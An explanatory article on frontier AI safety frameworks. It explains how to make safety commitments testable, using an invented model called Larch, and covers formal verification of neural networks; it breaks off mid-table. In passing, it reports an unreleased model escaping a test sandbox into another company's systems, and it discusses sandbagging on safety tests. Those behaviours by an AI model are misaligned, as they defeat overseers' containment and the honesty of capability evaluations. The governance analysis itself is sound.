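# Standards for safety frameworks in AI reasoning systems: what makes a protocol verifiable

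## What is a safety framework for an AI reasoning system?

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its AI models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm counts as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic loss runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies deal with lesser harms under other policies. In a framework, the company's central promise is that if a model proves able to do something dangerous, the company will put protections in place before going further, and will hold the model back if it cannot do so.

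### The main frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the newest of the three best-known documents; its first version appeared on 17 May 2024.

Later that month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement under which each would publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reproduces the main terms in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The signatories promised to assess the risks of their models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they meant to stay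 below them, and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all. Half a year later, METR still counted only the three detailed policies that predated the summit. It found eight elements that all three shared, including protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, conditions for halting development, and rules for changing the policy itself.

Companies do change them, and often.

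| Company and framework | First version | Latest version and date | Risks with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
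| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

The lists only partly overlap. A model that is good at breaking into computers can cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically for cyberattacks. OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three, and in August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had imagined years before.

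Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework. Some laws now refer to such documents, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union.

### Why the claim must cover the deployed system

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. A reasoning system is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. It often has access to tools such as a web browser or a terminal for running code.

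A model's reasoning matters to safety in two ways. First, it can add capability. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning unlock new abilities with less training than older methods needed, which leaves less time between rounds of tests. Second, it gives an overseer something to read. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which a monitor can catch more easily than one that doesn't. This protection works only as long as the written reasoning keeps revealing what the model is about to do, so OpenAI measures that property during training and before deployment.

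People outside a laboratory use a deployed system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, permissions and monitoring. The same model can run in a chat window with a strict filter, or inside the company as a programming agent with access to internal code and fewer restrictions. A test result from one system may not hold for the other. OpenAI distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and uses different protections at each stage. During training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, it relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments.

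In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of such a sandbox during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no monitoring was running on the model because, according to the chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The company now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its more capable models. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20% more computing. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that the monitoring was missing, because monitoring is part of the system around the model.

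### From risk to report: the steps for one invented model

Suppose a company has trained a reasoning model named Larch. Before anyone can call Larch safe, the company's staff have to write a threat model, a specific account of who might do what harm with the system. For example, a criminal gang with no expert hackers might use Larch to shut down hospital networks across a country. OpenAI applies five criteria at this stage. There must be a plausible path to severe harm and a way to measure the capability involved. The harm must also be large enough in scale, be something people could not already cause with older tools, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The hospital scenario would meet these criteria, but a fear that Larch will make people lazier writers would not.

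Requiring dangers to be measurable can keep a serious one off the main list if nobody yet knows how to measure it. OpenAI keeps a second list for capabilities that need more study or that are dangerous mainly because of how they affect other safeguards. One entry is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use.

Next the company sets a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk that triggers a required response. The threshold for Larch is "can complete an intrusion into a reasonably well-defended network without human help". OpenAI has two levels, High, which requires strong safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development as well. Google DeepMind sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. In April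 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

The company then builds twenty practice networks and tests whether Larch can break into them. Larch gets into two with a single attempt and no tools, and into nine with a terminal, time to reason at length and several attempts. The difference comes from elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If the company had stopped at two, it would have underestimated Larch. Google DeepMind's policy is to give the model suitable software and computing power in its tests, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" meant to trip before a model reaches the critical level. Larch's company had set its alert at five of the twenty networks, so a result of nine triggers a closer look.

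That assessment calls for judgement. Larch's testers must decide, for example, whether the practice networks are "reasonably well-defended", given that real networks have staff who notice intruders. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve some "subjective analysis", because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. After some argument, Larch's testers decide that the model has reached the threshold.

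The response is to add safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as filters, access restrictions or security controls. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others limit what users can get from the model. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of the second kind, which the policy's web page still describes (Anthropic, 2026): controls on who gets access, classifiers (models that sort text into harmless and suspicious) that check requests and answers in real time, slower and deeper monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round the restrictions. Larch's company puts a filter on hacking requests, exempts security professionals whose identity it has verified, and secures the weights. It then hires people to attack the filter. They get past it twice in a week, and engineers fix both flaws. The danger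 that remains once the safeguards are working is called residual risk.

Somebody has to decide whether that remainder is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models are already as risky, the board and the trust must approve it explicitly. At both companies, the people who decide belong to the organisation that gains from a release. Larch's company could restrict the model to a few customers or shelve it, but it chooses a general release with the filter on.

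The last step is to report. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which it has promised every three to six months. These cover all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Larch's system card gives the result of nine out of twenty and includes a paragraph on the filter. An outside reader cannot inspect the practice networks, repeat the attack on the filter, or find out how close the argument over the threshold was.

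### Precise, kept, effective

Disputes about frameworks tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the company's promise is precise, whether the company kept it, and whether keeping it would make the system safe.

Precision concerns only the wording of a commitment. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, so outsiders can check whether each one appears on time. They have no such check when Google DeepMind promises to bring residual risk to "an acceptable level", taking into account, among other things, what rival models can already do. Testability needs its own criteria. Vague wording is not always evasive, because a number chosen too early can be precise but useless. Anthropic says it leaves much open because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or what protections will then be enough.

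A company's records can show whether it kept its commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also reported that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic could measure the delay exactly because it had committed to a specific interval, and the public knows about the delay because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

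The same episode shows that keeping a safety commitment is different from making a system safe. According to Anthropic, the extra three days let its staff improve their elicitation, so the late evaluations were better than they would have been on time. The missing techniques seem like the more serious lapse because they can make a model appear weaker than it is, although Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The company then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, which made the commitment easier to keep. Whether this improved safety depends on how fast the models improve between tests.

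Anthropic has also justified a weaker promise by its expected effect on safety. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The current policy recommends stronger standards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That may well be right, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer unconditional promises to hold the company to.

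### Mathematical and procedural assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that a safety claim is true, together with the evidence that justifies it. A company's confidence does not count as assurance until someone can examine the evidence for it.

Mathematical assurance is a guarantee that follows from stated assumptions. For example, shop software checks a bank card number by doubling every second digit, subtracting nine from any result above nine, and adding everything up. The total for a valid card is a multiple of ten. Each of the ten digits adds a different value from zero to nine, whether doubled or not, so mistyping one digit changes the total by between one and nine. The new total cannot be a multiple of ten, which proves that the software catches every such error without anyone having to test them all. The guarantee assumes that only one digit is wrong. The check misses a swap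 of a neighbouring 0 and 9, and it cannot detect a stolen number typed correctly. Mathematical assurance can also be a statistical bound, which gives an upper limit on a failure rate at a stated level of confidence, provided that the test cases resemble future cases.

Procedural assurance is evidence that the right people carried out the prescribed steps and recorded them. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, staff write down the fridge temperature twice a day and sign the sheet. If they didn't fill in the entries later, an inspector can learn from the sheet that they checked the thermometer on schedule, but not whether the thermometer is accurate or the fish is fresh. Anthropic has committed to a third-party review of this kind about once a year, which will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would not need to judge whether the model is dangerous to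 confirm that the chief executive approved a Risk Report and that the board received it.

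## What makes a safety commitment testable?

A safety commitment is testable if one can say in advance what observation would show that the company had broken it. For example, a reviewer can confirm that an executive approved a report, but has nothing comparable to look for when a company promises "an acceptable level" of risk.

Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues addressed a similar problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), three years before the first company published a safety framework. AI developers had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell which developers followed them. The group wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that other people can use evidence and argument to judge as more or less likely to be true. It proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, including outside audits, rewards for people who find safety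 flaws, audit trails, and accurate measurement of the computing power a project uses.

A commitment is about what a company will do if something happens later, so it needs more parts than a claim about how things are. The nine parts are the system version it covers, an observable trigger, a measurable threshold, a test method fixed in advance, a pass or fail rule, a consequence, a named decision-maker, a checker with access, and a record of changes. Most of these are based on two works about how to judge and build safety frameworks.

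### A rubric for whole frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging a company's policy and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. Graders mark each criterion from A, the gold standard, to F.

| Category | Criterion | What graders ask | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
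| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | 4 |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | 4 |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? | 2 |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
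| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework and its use? | 2 |

In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, testability falls mostly under transparency. They observe that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the company has promised. Their standard for completeness is demanding, since the description should let a third party carry out the framework without the company's help, just as a scientist's account of a method should let others repeat the experiment. That includes the pass or fail criteria for each evaluation. Other parts of the rubric also bear on testability. Under compliance, graders ask who is responsible for the framework and whether somebody separate oversees that person. Under external scrutiny, they ask whether third parties audit the company's practice, ideally about once a year.

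A framework with clear sentences but useless thresholds could earn an A for transparency and an F for credibility. A single overall mark would hide this difference, which is one reason to keep the seven grades separate, as Alaga and colleagues recommend. They admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may give inconsistent marks. They also admit that the rubric includes no sample commitments. Without these, a company with a D for transparency would learn that its wording was poor but not how to rewrite it.

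### Tying a threshold to a risk

A threshold can be measurable and still have no connection to any danger. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) try to connect the two by starting from a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. The company then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurable threshold. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of hacking requests that a filter stops.

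Suppose the makers of Larch, the invented model that broke into nine of twenty practice networks, will accept one chance in a hundred per year that a gang uses it to shut down a hospital network. Their experts expect twenty gangs a year to try. If Larch can break into a quarter of such networks, five attacks a year would succeed without a filter. To reduce that to 0.01 a year, the filter may let through only one attempt in 500, so it must stop 99.8% of them. If Larch can break into nine networks in twenty, nine attacks a year would succeed without a filter, and the filter may let through only one attempt in 900.

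So, for a fixed risk tolerance, each level of capability has its own minimum level of protection. Campos and colleagues make this a general rule and add that a company that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development until it can. They expect that companies will mostly have to adjust capability rather than protection, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks from advanced AI.

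The weak point in the calculation is the figure of twenty gangs. If two hundred tried, the filter could let through at most one attempt in 5,000. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses the same terms, calls for companies to justify each pair of thresholds with a risk model, because the pair is only as good as the estimates behind it. Campos and colleagues suggest one way to get such estimates is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous reasons, and may then revise their answers. Experts could use it to choose test tasks that correspond to a real level of danger. The result would still be a judgement, but the experts would have written it down before the test, and others could challenge it.

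### Repairing one sentence

Suppose Larch's developer promises in its policy to "apply appropriate safeguards to models with high cyber capability." The company releases Larch with a filter on hacking requests, and two outside assessors, Osei and Varga, have to decide whether it kept its promise. Osei thinks that breaking into nine of twenty networks shows high capability, and that the filter was not appropriate because hired attackers beat it twice in a week. Varga thinks the capability was not high, because a good human team would have broken into all twenty networks, and so the policy did not require a filter. More facts about Larch would not settle this, because the assessors disagree about what the policy's words mean.

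The company first specifies the system by replacing "models" with "each version of Larch, with its tools, instructions and filters, wherever staff or customers use it". Developers keep changing a model after testing it, so a result from March may not hold for the version on sale in June. Osei and Varga now agree that the promise covers the company's internal programming agent as well as the public chat window. They could still disagree about whether a small update creates a new version, so the company adds that any change to the weights, tools, instructions or filters does.

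As written, the company could keep this promise by never testing anything, because it would then never learn that a capability was high. The promise needs to tie testing to an observable event, with wording such as "before anyone outside the test team can use a new version, we will test its cyber capability". Access logs show when the first outsider gained access, so the assessors can agree on whether a test was due and whether it was done in time. They still have not agreed on what "high" means.

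The company therefore sets the threshold at the point where Larch "can break into a quarter of well-maintained company networks without human help". Varga now points to the run without tools, in which Larch got into two networks, and Osei to the run with tools, in which it got into nine. Both results are genuine, but only the second meets the threshold.

Only a test method that the company fixed before seeing any results can decide between them. The company specifies twenty fresh practice networks with current security updates and working alarms. Larch gets a terminal and ten attempts at each network. The number of attempts matters because, if Larch has a one-in-ten chance of getting in on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten. The method must also specify how much elicitation is enough, so the company decides that the testers will keep improving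 Larch's instructions and tools until a full week of work brings no new break-in. Osei may object that a gang with six months to spend would get further. Varga may ask whether reaching a server's login page counts as breaking in.

The company can answer Varga with a pass or fail rule that counts a break-in only if Larch retrieves a marked file from the main server. The rule must also allow for chance. The company's threshold is the ability to break into a quarter of all such networks. If it drew the line at five break-ins out of twenty attempts, it would clear a model exactly at that threshold about 41% of the time. It draws the line at three instead, which clears such a model about 9% of the time. Alaga and colleagues would call this a safety margin. The lower line also causes more false alarms, since a model that can break into only a tenth of networks will reach three about one time in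 three. Osei and Varga can still disagree about where the line should be, but not about whether Larch crossed it.

The commitment still says "appropriate safeguards", which leaves the consequence open. The company replaces the phrase with the control threshold from its risk model, so nobody outside the test team may use the version until the filter stops at least 99.8% of requests for help with an attack. Varga wants to test the filter on requests from ordinary users, but Osei wants to use requests from professionals who know how filters work, so the company has to write a method and a pass rule for the filter as well.

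A testable commitment also names who must apply it before a launch. If the policy names no one, each team can assume that another is responsible. Suppose a company requires its head of security to sign the decision within five working days and excludes the product team from making it. Assessors can check for the signature, but they may disagree about whether the head of security, whose bonus depends on the company's sales, was free to refuse.

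So far, Osei and Varga have worked from the company's summary. A checker with access can read the logs, repeat some of the break-ins on the actual model, and publish the results. The checker would still have to confirm that the model being tested is the version customers use.

The last part is a record of changes. Having seen the result of nine, the company could raise its threshold from a quarter of networks to a half and then report, truthfully, that Larch falls below it. A dated record of the old wording, the new wording and the reason lets the assessors establish which text was in force, even if they think the reason was a poor one. The sentence now reads:

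> We will test each new version of Larch against twenty practice networks, using our published method, before anyone outside the test team can use it. Any change to the weights, tools, instructions or filters makes a new version. If a version breaks into three or more networks, nobody outside the test team will use it until its filter stops at least 99.8% of attack requests in our published filter test. The head of security will sign the decision within five working days. An outside assessor may read all logs, repeat any part of the tests and publish the findings. We will publish every change to this commitment with its date and reason, and no change will apply to a version we have already tested.

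The company's promise has grown from eleven words to more than a hundred. Osei could still conclude that the company kept it and that Larch is dangerous, for instance because real hospitals are easier to break into than the practice networks. But her argument would now be about hospital security, which someone could check by examining real hospitals.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Some public statements about AI safety do not aim for this kind of precision. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published ten principles that came out of the meeting. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) gives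 the aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people can judge later choices. In Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions of values.

The headings are broad, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design", but the text under them is more detailed. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports that the drafters want rigorous testing before deployment, though "rigorous", like "appropriate", would have to be made specific before the commitment could be tested. The drafters also name absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems.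 These limits will require international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

The most concrete article is headed "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) summarizes it as saying that humans must still make decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, and that a ceremonial sign-off is not enough. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), people should also be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security.

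Suppose that Osei and Varga have to apply this article to a hospital where a reasoning system recommends which patients should get an intensive-care bed. The denial of care gives them a rough trigger, but they may disagree about whether it covers a patient whom the system moves down a waiting list. They must also decide whether the duty falls on the hospital or on the company that built the system. The word "ceremonial" is the hardest to apply. If a doctor approves two hundred recommendations in an afternoon and rejects none, the assessors cannot tell from her approval rate whether she has stopped reading them or the system is very good.

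A hospital could turn the word into a measurement. Its auditors could slip twenty invented patients into the doctor's queue, each with a plainly wrong recommendation, and count how many recommendations she rejects. If she missed more than two, the hospital would stop using the system for these decisions until it had reduced her workload and repeated the test. Osei and Varga might then argue about whether the planted mistakes resemble real ones, which are seldom so plain. A criminal court and an army would each need a different measurement. The principle is broad because it has to cover all the testable commitments that can be derived from it.

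It would therefore be unfair to fail the article for lacking a number. The lack of a consequence and a checker is more serious, because even a broad statement can have those. The principles carry no enforcement and no duty to report, as Freedom Bunker notes, and no body checks whether companies follow them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker reports that none of them formally signed and that royal sources treat their help with the drafting and their attendance at the launch as voluntary support. An assessor would therefore have to show that Nvidia had agreed to the article before holding the company to it.

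Thesis9 still sees some value in the text because campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote it when a company does the opposite. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, considers it unfinished. In the foundation's announcement, he says it is up to engineers to put the principles into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing, verifying and monitoring systems as they change. His list overlaps considerably with the nine parts.

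### The case against precision

Exact rules go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The repaired commitment on Larch would already have failed in this way, because it is triggered only when someone outside the test team gets access. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during testing, so a company could have fully kept the Larch commitment and still had that accident.

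A company can meet this objection by fixing the rules for changing a threshold as firmly as the threshold itself. Alaga and colleagues want frameworks to be living documents that ideally state the conditions under which they are valid and when the company must update them before going further. Larch's makers could promise a review every six months, and another after any serious incident that the commitment did not cover. A stricter threshold could take effect at once. A looser one could take effect only sixty days after the company published its reasons and an outside assessor's opinion of them. For the first version under a new threshold, the testers would run both the old test and the new one and publish both results, so that readers could tell how much of any change in the verdict was due to the model and how much to the new test. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have lengthened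 its testing interval from three months to six, but only after justifying the change to outsiders.

Exact tests are also easier to game. In a test for dangerous abilities, the company benefits if the model appears less capable than it is. Developers who knew the twenty practice networks could train Larch to refuse to attack those networks while leaving the underlying skill intact, or could tune the filter to the known list of attack requests. They might even do this by accident if descriptions of the tests got into the training data. The usual defence is to publish the method and keep the individual networks secret, with the outside assessor building new ones each time. This partly conflicts with the demand that outsiders be able to repeat everything, though the assessor could release the old networks once they were no longer needed. New networks may also be easier or harder than the old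 ones. The testers can check by running an older model, whose results they already know, on both sets.

A third complaint is that rules crowd out judgement. Suppose Larch gets into three networks only because a technician left the same default password on each of them. Under the rule it has crossed the threshold, though a sensible person would say that the test was faulty. One reply is to let the head of security add safeguards below the threshold whenever something looks wrong, but not waive them above it. If she thinks the test was faulty, she can give the assessor a written reason and have the testers repair the networks and repeat the test, while the version stays with the test team. This will cause some needless delays, and whether they are justified depends on the harm in question. A few lost weeks seem acceptable when an attack could shut down a country's hospitals, but the same rule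 would be absurd for a model that could do only trivial harm.

Testable commitments have another drawback that no drafting can remove. A company that knows outsiders will hold it to its exact words has a reason to choose easy ones, and it may set a threshold it does not expect to reach for years. A vague but sincere promise could then protect people better than a precise one. However, outsiders have no way to see whether a promise is sincere, while an easy threshold is visible to them. Graders using the rubric would mark it down for credibility, and anyone who doubted the risk model could ask for the number of gangs.

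Scientific uncertainty justifies less vagueness than companies sometimes suggest. A developer that does not yet know what level of hacking skill is dangerous has good reason to leave the threshold, test method, and pass rule open. It can still specify which model versions the commitment covers, what event will trigger testing, who will decide, and which outsider may read the records. It can also commit to publishing a threshold before it sees the model's results.

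## What can a proof establish about the model itself?

The testers who tried Larch on twenty practice networks cannot be certain how it would do on a twenty-first. A proof, like the one about mistyped card numbers, can cover cases that nobody has tried. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that produces such proofs. It starts with a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and a mathematical model of that system. The proof shows that the specification holds for every input in a stated set.

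Neural networks seem well suited to proof because they are already mathematical functions, completely defined by their weights and structure. Engineers who want to prove something about a bridge must first build a mathematical model of it. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The hard parts are finding a proof in a reasonable time and a specification worth proving.

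### A proof about two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

> h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
>
> h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
>
> y = h1 + h2

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each quantity in turn. The first neuron reaches its maximum of 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and the second reaches its maximum of 1 only when both inputs are 1. Adding these maximums gives an upper bound of 2 on y. The bound is true, but it doesn't prove the specification, because the two neurons can't reach their maximums at the same time.

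A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can avoid this problem by splitting the range of x2 at 0.5. If x2 is between 0 and 0.5, h1 is still at most 1, but h2 is at most 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If x2 is between 0.5 and 1, h1 is at most 0.5 and h2 is at most 1. Every input falls in one of these two ranges, and y is at most 1.5 in both, which completes the proof.

Interval bounds are sound, meaning that the network can never exceed them, but incomplete, meaning that they can fail to prove a true claim. When a verifier "did not prove" a property, an assessor therefore needs to know whether it found a counterexample or reached no conclusion. For the claim that y never exceeds 0.9, one counterexample is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 1.

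Verifiers repeat the splitting automatically in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute a limit for each piece, set aside the pieces where the limit is low enough, and split the rest again. This can take a lot of computation. The true maximum of y is 1, and cutting the range of x2 into n equal slices gives a limit of 1 + 1/n. Proving that y never exceeds 1.1 takes ten slices, proving that it never exceeds 1.01 takes a hundred, and no number of slices can prove that it never exceeds 1.

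A verifier can prove that last claim by splitting on the neurons instead. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its total on. If both pass their totals on, y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If only one does, y equals that neuron's total, which is also at most 1. If neither does, y is 0. Four cases are enough here, but the number can double with every extra neuron. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by ninety zeros.

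Tighter limits reduce the need for splitting. When a neuron's total z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. Adding these cancels x2, so y is at most x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This proves the specification without splitting because the lines account for the fact that a higher x2 lowers one neuron's total and raises the other's. Adding one split at 0.5 lowers the limit to about 1.33.

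### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best verifiers combine straight-line bounds of this kind with branch and bound, and run them on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how the leading tools performed when the organisers ran them on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Thirteen tools competed on 24 sets of problems that year. The main track had eight teams and 16 sets the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

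The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This 94% success rate doesn't show that verification is close to complete, because the participants vote on which problems count and the networks are small.

| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Typical specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the same class |
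| ACAS Xu | Gives aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Limits on the output across ranges of five flight measurements |
| ViT | Labels small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every input value by up to 1/255 leaves the label the same |
| VGGNet-16 | Labels photographs | 138 million | Changing between one and all 150,528 input values slightly leaves the label the same |

The specifications for the last two require local robustness, which means that small changes to one input do not change the answer, so a proof for one photograph does not apply to another. Other problems in the contest concern whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay within the grid's physical limits.

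Even image classifiers trained for provable robustness can be too hard to verify. One team ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 problems, or about 5%, and on 14% of those from one network. That network labelled 85% of the test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% that the label would stay correct under small changes. Accuracy was lower in two networks trained to withstand changes four times as large, which labelled only about 57% of the pictures correctly.

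Verifiers are software and have bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from the last. The last tool's author blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Some problem sets exist only to catch such errors and contain counterexamples planted where the usual searches miss them. In the long run, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Outside assessors would benefit most from this, because they could then accept a company's proof without trusting the company's verifier.

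Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a network with a proven limit of 1 might return 1.0000001 when it runs. The organisers chose one version of the software that runs the networks and used it to settle disputed answers, but they acknowledge that borderline results could differ on another version. A company that runs its model on several kinds of chip would have to leave a margin or prove the property for each kind.

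### The gap to language models

Language models are transformers, a type of network that is particularly difficult to verify. The transformers in the ViT problems have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them so that the tools had a chance of verifying them. They label about 60% of pictures correctly. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either ViT transformer. *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 preprint from the team behind NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool in the contest, describes a way to represent sets of values in large GPT models, but the contest had no problem of that kind. One competing tool can handle larger networks by estimating from samples, but its guarantee is then only statistical.

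Even a faster verifier would need a precisely defined property to prove. For a picture, "a small change" has a natural numerical meaning. It is harder to define for a sentence, because changing one word can reverse the meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. safeNLP offers a partial solution. It generates many rewordings of a sentence, such as a user asking whether the chatbot is a robot, and uses a language model to convert each version into a list of numbers. It then finds the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier, with 128 neurons in its hidden layer, gives the same answer everywhere in that box.

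This proof is useful but narrow. It covers the classifier, but not the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. Larch's developer could do this by proving that its filter blocks every point in a thousand boxes around known requests for help with an attack. The hired attackers who got past the filter twice in a week would then look for a request outside the boxes. The proof couldn't show that the filter stops 99.8% of all attack requests, because nobody has described the full set of them.

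Reasoning makes the task harder. A reasoning system produces its text piece by piece, and for each piece it runs the whole network again with everything it has written so far as part of the input. A proof about its final answer would have to follow the possible values through thousands of runs. If the system uses tools, the proof would also have to allow for everything a website or terminal might return.

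### Guaranteed safe AI

The contest's specifications cover a network's inputs and outputs, but safety frameworks are about what happens afterwards, such as whether a hospital loses its computers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to extend proofs to these outcomes. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous.

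| Component | What it does | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the system's outputs will cause | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A model proven to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | People judge by intuition | A complete statement of everything people might want |
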